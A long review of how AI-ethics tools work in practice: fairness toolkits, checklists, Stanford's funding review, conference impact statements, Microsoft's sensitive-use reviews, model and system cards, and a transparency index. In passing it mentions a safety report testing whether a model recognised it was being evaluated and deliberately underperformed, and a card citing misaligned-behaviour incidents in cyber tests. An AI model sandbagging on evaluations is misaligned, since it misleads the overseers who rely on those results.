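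A discussion at the start of a project can prevent this error. In Madaio and colleagues' follow-up, a data science manager who had used a different ethics checklist said that coworkers sometimes asked later in a project why the model included race or gender. The manager could remind them they had agreed at the start that they needed the information to measure differences between groups.

In the 2023 study by Balayn and others, practitioners ran every available metric and then picked some to justify their model. With the hiring data, they could have reached almost any conclusion. They could have accurately reported equal selection rates, a perfect impact ratio and an average odds difference of zero. Choosing the fairness criteria before testing, as the checklist recommends, would make such selective reporting harder.

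Later studies describe more regular use of the toolkits. Many teams used to test for fairness only after a public scandal. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023 many practitioners have used the toolkits in their daily work, and that they value not having to write every test from scratch. One study that Deng and colleagues review found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations helped them learn and adopt the toolkits.

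That support seems to matter more than a formal requirement. The review found organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare that officially required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic help or experts to do it, so the testing remained improvised. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said deadlines left time only for superficial tests. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) warned that people may misuse or ignore tools that do not suit their workflows and incentives.

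The newer findings are compatible with the older ones, since a developer can run a toolkit every week and still choose the wrong measure. Reports of misunderstanding also continue up to 2025. Routine use is encouraging mainly because teams that already test their models need only better training and don't have to be persuaded to test.

### How well the toolkits fit generative AI

Most fairness toolkits were made for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". They still work when a company uses a language model as a classifier. If a chatbot reads job applications and replies "yes" or "no", the hiring team can put its answers into Fairlearn, just as it would with any other classifier's.

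Free text is harder to test. If the chatbot wrote reference letters instead, there would be no single correct letter to compare each output with, and the developer would have to turn the letters into numbers before using a toolkit. For example, the developer could request 500 letters for women and 500 for otherwise identical men, and have a second model mark every letter that mentions leadership. Fairlearn could then compare the rates for women and men. But this test would miss a condescending tone in letters that praise women's leadership, and it would repeat any bias in the second model's marking.

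The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review had trouble defining a fair output when a system can produce so many different ones and it is unclear which groups they affect. People who work on chatbots wanted tests that could detect emotional manipulation, invented facts or an inappropriate tone across whole conversations. The standard fairness libraries largely lack such tests. Farsight, a newer tool that researchers designed with ten industry practitioners, helps developers think of possible harms while they are still writing and testing prompts for a language model.

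The Madaio checklist should adapt better than the toolkits, because questions about who might suffer harm apply to a chatbot as much as to a classifier. Its items on data and model design are less useful to a company that uses a model built by another firm. The company often can't inspect the training data, and that firm may know little about the company's users. If the company hires a third firm to test for bias, the personal data needed for the test may belong to yet another organisation. The 2020 participants were already asking how to handle datasets they didn't control, and far more product teams face this problem now.

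### Staff who think it does not apply to them

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to study staff with little interest in ethics, a group that most research on ethics tools misses. They began at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, training and personal coaching on responsible AI (RAI). They observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions.

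The data scientists mostly ignored these efforts. One skipped the fairness section of a design template and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. This evidence comes from a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. It still usefully complements interviews, since few people would volunteer that they had filled in a form without thinking.

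Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led these staff to assume that ethics concerned other people's products. So they built a system that used a language model to write short stories about harm that a participant's own project could cause. The stories had to be concrete, surprising and severe. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

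The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not advocates of responsible AI. Each participant listed possible harms from one of their own real projects, first without stories and then, for a different fairness goal, with stories. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the surprising stories or plainer ones of similar length that the model had written from one simple instruction.

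| | Plain stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, said about responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it", and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harm. After reading the surprising stories, the participant called them implausible but acknowledged that a coding model could work less well for people who don't write their code in English.

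Random assignment makes this better evidence than most research on ethics tools offers. The plain stories also show that having something to read made little difference by itself. But the doubled time doesn't show that participants thought twice as much, because they could request extra stories and a facilitator was listening to them think aloud. Some of the new categories may have come straight from the stories. Selecting stories for surprise and severity could also draw attention to dramatic accidents and away from common, dull problems, such as a form that rejects long surnames.

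Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had seen the surprising stories described specific steps, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection or checking training data more strictly. The three who had seen plain stories reported no concrete changes. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion from so few replies, and people who had changed something were probably more likely to answer.

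After their experiment on the ACM code of ethics, McNamara and colleagues wondered whether stories of well-known disasters might influence developers where a code does not. These results suggest that people who have heard those stories many times may be influenced more by an unfamiliar one about their own product.

### Box-ticking and the chance to object

In the 2023 study by Balayn and others, a participant called fairness "just a small checkbox" for many companies. Nahar and colleagues quote this complaint, and their own observations support it. A completed checklist can do harm if managers or customers take it as proof that someone examined the product carefully. Filling it in also takes time that the team could have spent on testing.

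The best defence of checklists is that they help the few people who already want to object. If fairness is already on the agenda, a junior designer can raise it as part of the normal procedure. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that people had to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" to raise concerns because there was no set time for it. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button", as in software security, and to be able to press it without being labelled a troublemaker.

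Surgical checklists are one precedent for this. They made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen. Software accessibility is another. One participant recalled that product teams at first launched software despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". Accessibility is an easier case, though, because it is fairly easy to check whether a screen reader can read a page. In the hiring example, two reasonable colleagues could disagree about whether there was a problem.

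Compulsory use may have more effect than critics fear. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) studied five student software projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method for ethical decisions from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, but all five projects used the method, so there was no comparison group. Students may also respond to a course requirement more readily than employees do to additional paperwork.

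In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field in which most people care strongly about the ethical purpose of their work. Some of their concerns led to changes in the technology or its rules, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped. A team can therefore have the discussion a checklist is meant to start and still build the same system.

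Most people who complete these checklists are probably just ticking boxes. A checklist may still be worthwhile if nine engineers complete it without thinking but it helps a tenth stop a harmful launch. That depends on whether someone with authority has to respond to the tenth engineer. A company can require such a response, much as some academic conferences require authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper, but most participants in the 2024 follow-up could not say who would decide that an item was complete.

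Companies could find out how often objections succeed. Under the Madaio checklist, teams should record why they could not fix a potential harm and what they plan to do about it. A company that does this could let researchers compare the records with its launch decisions and count the products it delayed, changed or abandoned.

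## Ethics review as a condition of funding or publication

Some universities, conferences and companies require a written ethical reflection before they approve work. Without one, researchers cannot get a grant or publish in the conference proceedings, and product teams cannot launch.

Grants and conference papers are a good place to study the effects of compulsory ethical reflection, although they may seem remote from AI deployment. Because the rules apply to every applicant or author, they reach people who would never use a checklist voluntarily, and uptake is nearly complete. It is still unclear whether people reflect properly and whether their work changes as a result.

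### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, but they protect the people who take part in a study. Under government rules, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards therefore decline to review a project that trains a model on existing data, even if a government could later use the model to track down dissidents.

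Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of a review they designed at Stanford University to fill this gap. They attached it to grants from a large AI institute at the university because most AI research needs funding but not a review board's approval. Grants also come early in a project, whereas by the time a paper is ready to publish, its authors have long since chosen their data and methods.

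The review has five steps:

1. Statement: researchers submit a statement, often about a page long, with their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design will follow them.
2. Merit review: the institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund and sends only those to the ethics panel.
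3. Panel feedback: at least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a contrasting field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. Revision: every team receives the comments. Some teams must also reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied.
5. Release of funds: the panel sends the institute its recommendation. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

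The designers added the part about principles and design after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers promised to test the software with diverse groups, consult experts on educational equity and design it for classrooms with a teacher present, and the panel accepted. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check on projects through their annual grant reports, which matters because researchers can easily forget such promises once they have the funding.

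In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" projects (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

A perfect pass rate could mean that the panel helped every team make a good plan, or that the panel was easy to satisfy. One seed project, on sensing stress at work, is consistent with both explanations. The researchers knew that oppressive employers might use such a sensor to monitor staff, but in their statement they offered little beyond taking privacy seriously. After a meeting and a further exchange, they promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This might influence other engineers, but it would do little to stop an employer who never reads the papers.

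### What the Stanford researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, including 67% of those who had been through a revision. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who had not had to revise would do so only if required.

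Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that "influenced" often meant a modest effect. Four named a concrete change, and two of these changes were significant. One engineer was rethinking the whole project to make privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely started. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about, which gives some support to reviewing projects early.

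All of this evidence is self-reported, and there was no control group. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few researchers said they had applied to this grant programme partly because of the review. Stanford might be able to run a better test once the panel has seen more projects. The panel uses its scores to help decide who must reply, so Stanford could compare projects just above and just below the cut-off, which should be similar in most other ways.

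The panel's comments are firmer evidence because they don't depend on what anyone remembers or wants to believe. The researchers compared the comments with the original statements and found that the panel had raised a new ethical issue for 26 of the 35 seed projects. For example, applicants mentioned harm to particular groups in 7 statements, while panelists brought it up for 11 projects. Some of the new issues may have been minor, but if people with a grant at stake overlook this much, a product team that completes a checklist alone probably does too.

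Expecting a critical reader also seems to have influenced teams. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology, so as not to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Self-interest may also have helped, since 73% of survey respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made reflection compulsory at the end of the research process by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to ethics experts, but the statements did not have to meet any standard of quality.

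Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and judged that 185 papers (10%) had opted out. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Some of that paper's co-authors contributed mainly by analysing the issues such statements cover.

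| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the conference had told them they need not. Few would have without the rule. But a survey of authors by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, found that just under half had spent less than an hour on their statement and the vast majority less than two. Two hours may be enough, since the Stanford engineer's team spent about as long. But unlike the surveyed authors, that team expected a panel to question what it wrote and could still change the project.

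The statements also tended to emphasize positive effects over negative ones. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude method, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals may mean it as a benefit without using a synonym of "positive". However, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of 300 statements, also found that some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly.

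Habit may be part of the reason, since many researchers know "broader impact" from grant applications. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the wording there usually stresses public benefit and gives applicants little incentive to bring up risks. NeurIPS gave its authors only limited guidance on how its own requirement differed. Ashurst and colleagues caution against judging the idea on a single year with so little preparation, which seems fair. Their data cannot show whether writing a statement changed anyone's later research.

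The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. After surveying authors and consulting others in the field, the conference's 2021 organisers replaced it with a checklist on responsible research, which asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill it with more results.

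### Ticking boxes at EMNLP

EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, uses a similar checklist. Its questions cover research ethics and risks to society as well as technical matters, such as how much computing power the authors used. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They are supposed to support a "yes" by citing a section of their paper and to explain most "no" answers.

EMNLP published the checklists of papers accepted for its 2025 meeting. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of them, with 73,922 answers. They wrote software that retrieved the text for 90.9% of the authors' references to passages in their papers. That text could be used to check whether the papers contain what their authors claimed, but Jinnath and Zhao left this for later work, so nobody knows yet how often a "yes" is true. They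 did find papers that cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical shortcomings.

What they measured instead was how carefully authors had completed the form. In the main track, which had 1,809 papers, they found three signs of trouble:

- In 53% of papers, the authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work.
- Of the 2,074 "no" answers that called for an explanation, 213 had none and 721 had one of ten words or fewer, about 45% in all.
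- In 281 papers (15.5%), the answers contradicted each other. Some authors said, for instance, that they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then that they had documented them.

Jinnath and Zhao conclude that the checklist does not adequately promote responsible research and that many authors comply only superficially. The contradictions are good evidence of carelessness, though most are probably harmless slips that better software would prevent.

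The other two figures are weaker evidence. Jinnath and Zhao say that the 53% dismissed the risks of their work, but they count only 223 "no" answers, about 12% of main-track papers. Most of the rest presumably chose "not applicable", which may be reasonable for some papers, such as one on the grammar of a dead language. Word counts are also a poor guide to quality. One of the paper's examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", would count as inadequate because it has only eight words.

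Authors also have a reason to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study of 10,405 submissions that used an earlier reproducibility checklist, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This doesn't prove that reviewers favor papers for answering "yes", because good papers probably meet more of the checklist's criteria. But some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question, apparently with little regard for what it asked.

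Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should block contradictory answers, reject empty explanations and set a minimum word count. These changes would make checklists more consistent and complete, though a minimum word count might only make the explanations longer. They also suggest that reviewers look harder at papers that don't discuss risks, which is more promising because authors would then have to convince a reviewer.

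### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft applies a condition like Stanford's to AI products and customer projects. Its staff must report a planned system if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company has separate rules on dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models.

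Microsoft's *Governing AI* describes a process in which a central team studies a project's impact assessment and works through the risks with the people building the system. The team takes especially novel or consequential cases to a panel of experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights. At the end, the team sets requirements that the project must meet to go ahead, in addition to the company's general rules. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* adds that senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases.

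Microsoft had reviewed more than 600 cases by May 2023. The total has since passed 1,900, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. These figures count submissions, so they show that staff use the process but not how often it alters a product. Microsoft gives only individual examples of changes and refusals.

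The clearest refusal was Microsoft's decision not to sell a California police department real-time facial recognition for officers' body cameras and patrol cars. The reviewers judged the deployment premature, partly because the technology was unreliable in uncontrolled conditions and partly because no law yet governed it. Executives might have refused without the review, and the department could have looked for another supplier. Still, giving up a sale is better evidence that a review changed a decision than a researcher's statement that the review was influential.

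Reviews more often end with added safeguards. Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, could include findings that the radiologist never made. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the product team met the reviewers' requirements by leaving the tool off by default and keeping each draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist had checked and approved it. For a service that imitates a real person's voice, the review led Microsoft to restrict who could buy it and to require the speaker's consent.

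These measures are sensible, but some would probably have come about without a review, since few hospitals would want unchecked text in patients' records. Microsoft also chose the examples itself, and a company has little reason to publicise a review that missed something.

The process depends on staff recognising a sensitive use. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a case in which they did. The team behind Copilot for Security, an assistant for people who defend computer networks, noticed during its own impact assessment that the product might meet the criteria, and submitted it early in development. Stanford's panel, by contrast, sees every proposal that the institute wants to fund. Microsoft's general pre-release checks, which covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, may catch some cases that teams fail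 to report. A team that underestimates its product's risks could still give reassuring answers in both processes.

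## Model cards and system cards

In a model card, the developer publishes what it knows about a model, and prospective users decide what to do with the information. Nobody has the power to hold up a project until they are satisfied, as Stanford's panel and Microsoft's reviewers do.

### The nine fields of a model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a standard record of one or two pages. The team, most of whom worked at Google, was responding to a series of failures discovered only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women.

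One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Field | What the developer reports | The smile detector's card, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, and what type of model it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotions |
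| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting, of which only age and gender could be tested |
| Metrics | The measures of error, and any cut-off score | Four error rates, at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible | Another part of the same set |
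| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Many false detections of smiles on older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and safeguards | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

Results for combinations of groups matter because results for each group alone can hide a problem. Suppose the detector makes 2 errors on 100 younger men, 10 on 100 older men, 10 on 100 younger women and 2 on 100 older women. The error rate is then 6% (12 out of 200) for men, women, younger people and older people. If a card gave only those four figures, the model would appear to work equally well for everyone, although it fails five times as often on older men as on older women.

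Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories.

The other sample card covers software that scores how toxic an online comment is. The software's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and a later version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a team that had to write a card before launch might find such a fault itself, in which case the card could be useful even if nobody read it. The toxicity software doesn't demonstrate this, because its developers improved it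 without a card.

### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list the intended uses and test the factors most likely to matter, but people use large language models for almost anything. The system cards that the leading AI companies now publish for these models concentrate on dangerous abilities and the safeguards around the model.

These documents can be very long. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about ten pages long, several times the length Mitchell and colleagues envisaged for a whole model card. One of its subsections covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

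Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers a single model released as two products, which differ mainly in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The term "system card" fits better than "model card" here because a description of the model alone would leave out this difference.

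The same card shows that a company may publish unfavourable results about its own product, at least when they are not serious enough to stop the launch. The model's performance on Anthropic's standard safety tests was mixed compared with its predecessor's. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

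Other fields in these cards have become shorter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the training data as diverse and names only broad origins, such as the public internet, business partners and users. It describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a reader who wants the details may need to read all three.

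### How a card is supposed to improve AI

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to have a reason to publish cards, because well-informed users can pick the model that best suits their purpose. If cards became standard, users could compare competing models on fairness and safety as well as accuracy. For this to make AI more responsible, four things have to happen:

1. Developers disclose the important facts accurately.
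2. Potential users read the cards and can compare them.
3. Users choose more suitable or safer models as a result.
4. Careless developers lose enough business to make them change.

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the person who writes it, and doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards.

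### What developers fill in

Deng and colleagues found that companies have taken up documentation more widely in recent years. But a card can still leave out what users most need. The largest study of this, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Only 42.8% of the models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

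The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most models had no card, so only about 7% of the models on the site had a section on limitations. Liang and colleagues found that 30.1% of those sections covered weaknesses in the data and 27.2% covered weaknesses in the model. Of the evaluation sections, 26.9% presented results, mostly averages over a whole test set. Such averages can hide the differences between groups that Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to show.

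Developers filled in the environmental impact section least, and model-building software had apparently used a fixed template to write 542 of the 639 that were completed. Few developers would have written one otherwise, so automatic drafting may do more to complete cards than encouragement does. But software can record a training run's electricity use much more easily than it can work out whom the model might harm.

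The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so some of this decline may come from newcomers uploading quick experiments rather than from established developers becoming less careful.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards from the same site and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% listed uses to avoid, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model gives a particular answer. Newer cards may be fuller, but the small sample and different criteria mean these figures can't establish that cards have improved since 2022. Developers still seem most thorough about technical matters, which is also the information other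 developers need to get a model running.

### The trial on 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to test whether a good card affects a model's downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team published 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then used difference-in-differences to compare these models with 92 similar models that got no new card, measuring the change in average weekly downloads from the three weeks before publication to the three weeks after.

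In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison group, so the estimated effect was near zero. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

In their discussion, Liang and colleagues describe the overall result as a moderate increase, but only the smaller batch showed one. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have reduced downloads after the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within about three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. The second batch had only 16 models, so one or two that became popular for some other reason could account for much of the rise. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

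Even if cards reliably increased downloads, this would not show that people were using models more responsibly. A developer building a photo app for care homes might read that a smile detector often wrongly detects smiles on older men, and choose another model. The card would have served its purpose by preventing a download. Someone else might download the model because the card has clear installation instructions, and never read the warnings. A better experiment would give developers a task and several candidate models, then count how many choose one that works for the people it will affect.

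### Whether users can compare cards

Models are hard to compare even for people who read every card. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) describe a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. They note that laboratories often test different things, and that two laboratories reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings. Scores on several well-known benchmarks are so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Some of the most important statements, such as OpenAI's description of its Astra model as its "most aligned", are not test results. Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing the published evidence into Pokémon-style cards, which may help a curious reader but can't make the results of different tests comparable.

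Models that do the same narrow job should be easier to compare. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card, with evaluation details, for a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms had previously depended on a few such classifiers, whose makers disclosed very little about them. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms now have the information they need to use a system of this kind as effectively as possible. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, is a co-author.

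They are probably right that a platform can use a classifier better if it knows how often the classifier is wrong. But to choose between classifiers, a platform still needs the same figure for each one. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the makers were reluctant to be the first to disclose, which suggests that those companies expected to lose more than they gained. It is too soon to know whether any platform now finds more of these images or accuses fewer innocent people.

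### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of what developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It is the latest edition of a project that began in 2023, and it scores 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information about their flagship models. Of these items, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

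A company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies then had a chance to correct the scores or disclose more, and this raised the average by almost ten points.

| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
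| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but the 17-point fall overstates the decline because the four companies new in 2025 averaged only about 22. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost about 5 or 6 points on average, as calculated from the published scores. Some of that loss may come from tougher questions, since only nine of the 100 items stayed the same.

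Specific omissions are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of data and computing power it used for training, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed this information a year later. Meta had published a technical report for its earlier model Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

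The companies disclose more about their models' abilities than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 published test results on abilities, nine listed the risks they had considered, and three published tests of how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorized the answers to questions it was trained on. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, which belong in the first field of the original model card.

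Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the items by calling the information proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods, which is a reasonable concern. Wan and colleagues also found that the privacy policies of Google, Amazon, Meta and others did not explain whether and how the company removes a user's data from its training data on request. Google's argument is harder to apply here, because a competitor could hardly exploit that information.

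The index offers some support for the idea that customers reward disclosure. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask questions because they take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product. IBM uses trust as a selling point for its models. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, but they also call OpenAI the world's most valuable private company. If OpenAI lost customers because of its opacity, the loss was not large enough to be obvious.

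All the large American developers except IBM and xAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a high one.

Direct requests from the researchers have had a clearer effect than customers have. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items, and some set up internal procedures to compile it. Several published new information again in 2025, when the number disclosing how they protect their models from theft rose to eight of the 13. The requests have changed companies' behaviour, but they depend on companies agreeing to answer.

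A score therefore also partly measures how much a company cooperated. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those for which the researchers had to search public sources. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM earned a point for disclosing that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, which is useful to economists but doesn't protect users from bad answers.

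### Models released without safety results

Safety results are most useful to customers before or at a model's launch, when they are deciding whether to adopt it. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested their flagship models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI had not done both. These findings cover models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon suggests that its practice has since changed. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on abilities help sell a model, whereas results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

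Chinese companies publish even less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, gives figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

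The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also goes back to 2021, when far fewer people used such models and developers were under less pressure to report on them. A similar count of every American release, including minor versions, might also find many without published safety tests. Still, customers choosing a Chinese model to download today usually have no published safety tests to guide them.

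Among the companies that declined to take part in the index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that serves other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The third reason is the most believable, since answering 100 questions takes weeks of work across several teams. It would be a less convincing reason for not completing an ordinary model card, if that typically takes 40 minutes.

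### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaking them began a year later. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if it has not signed the voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. The main exception is a summary of the training data, which the developer must publish using an official template.

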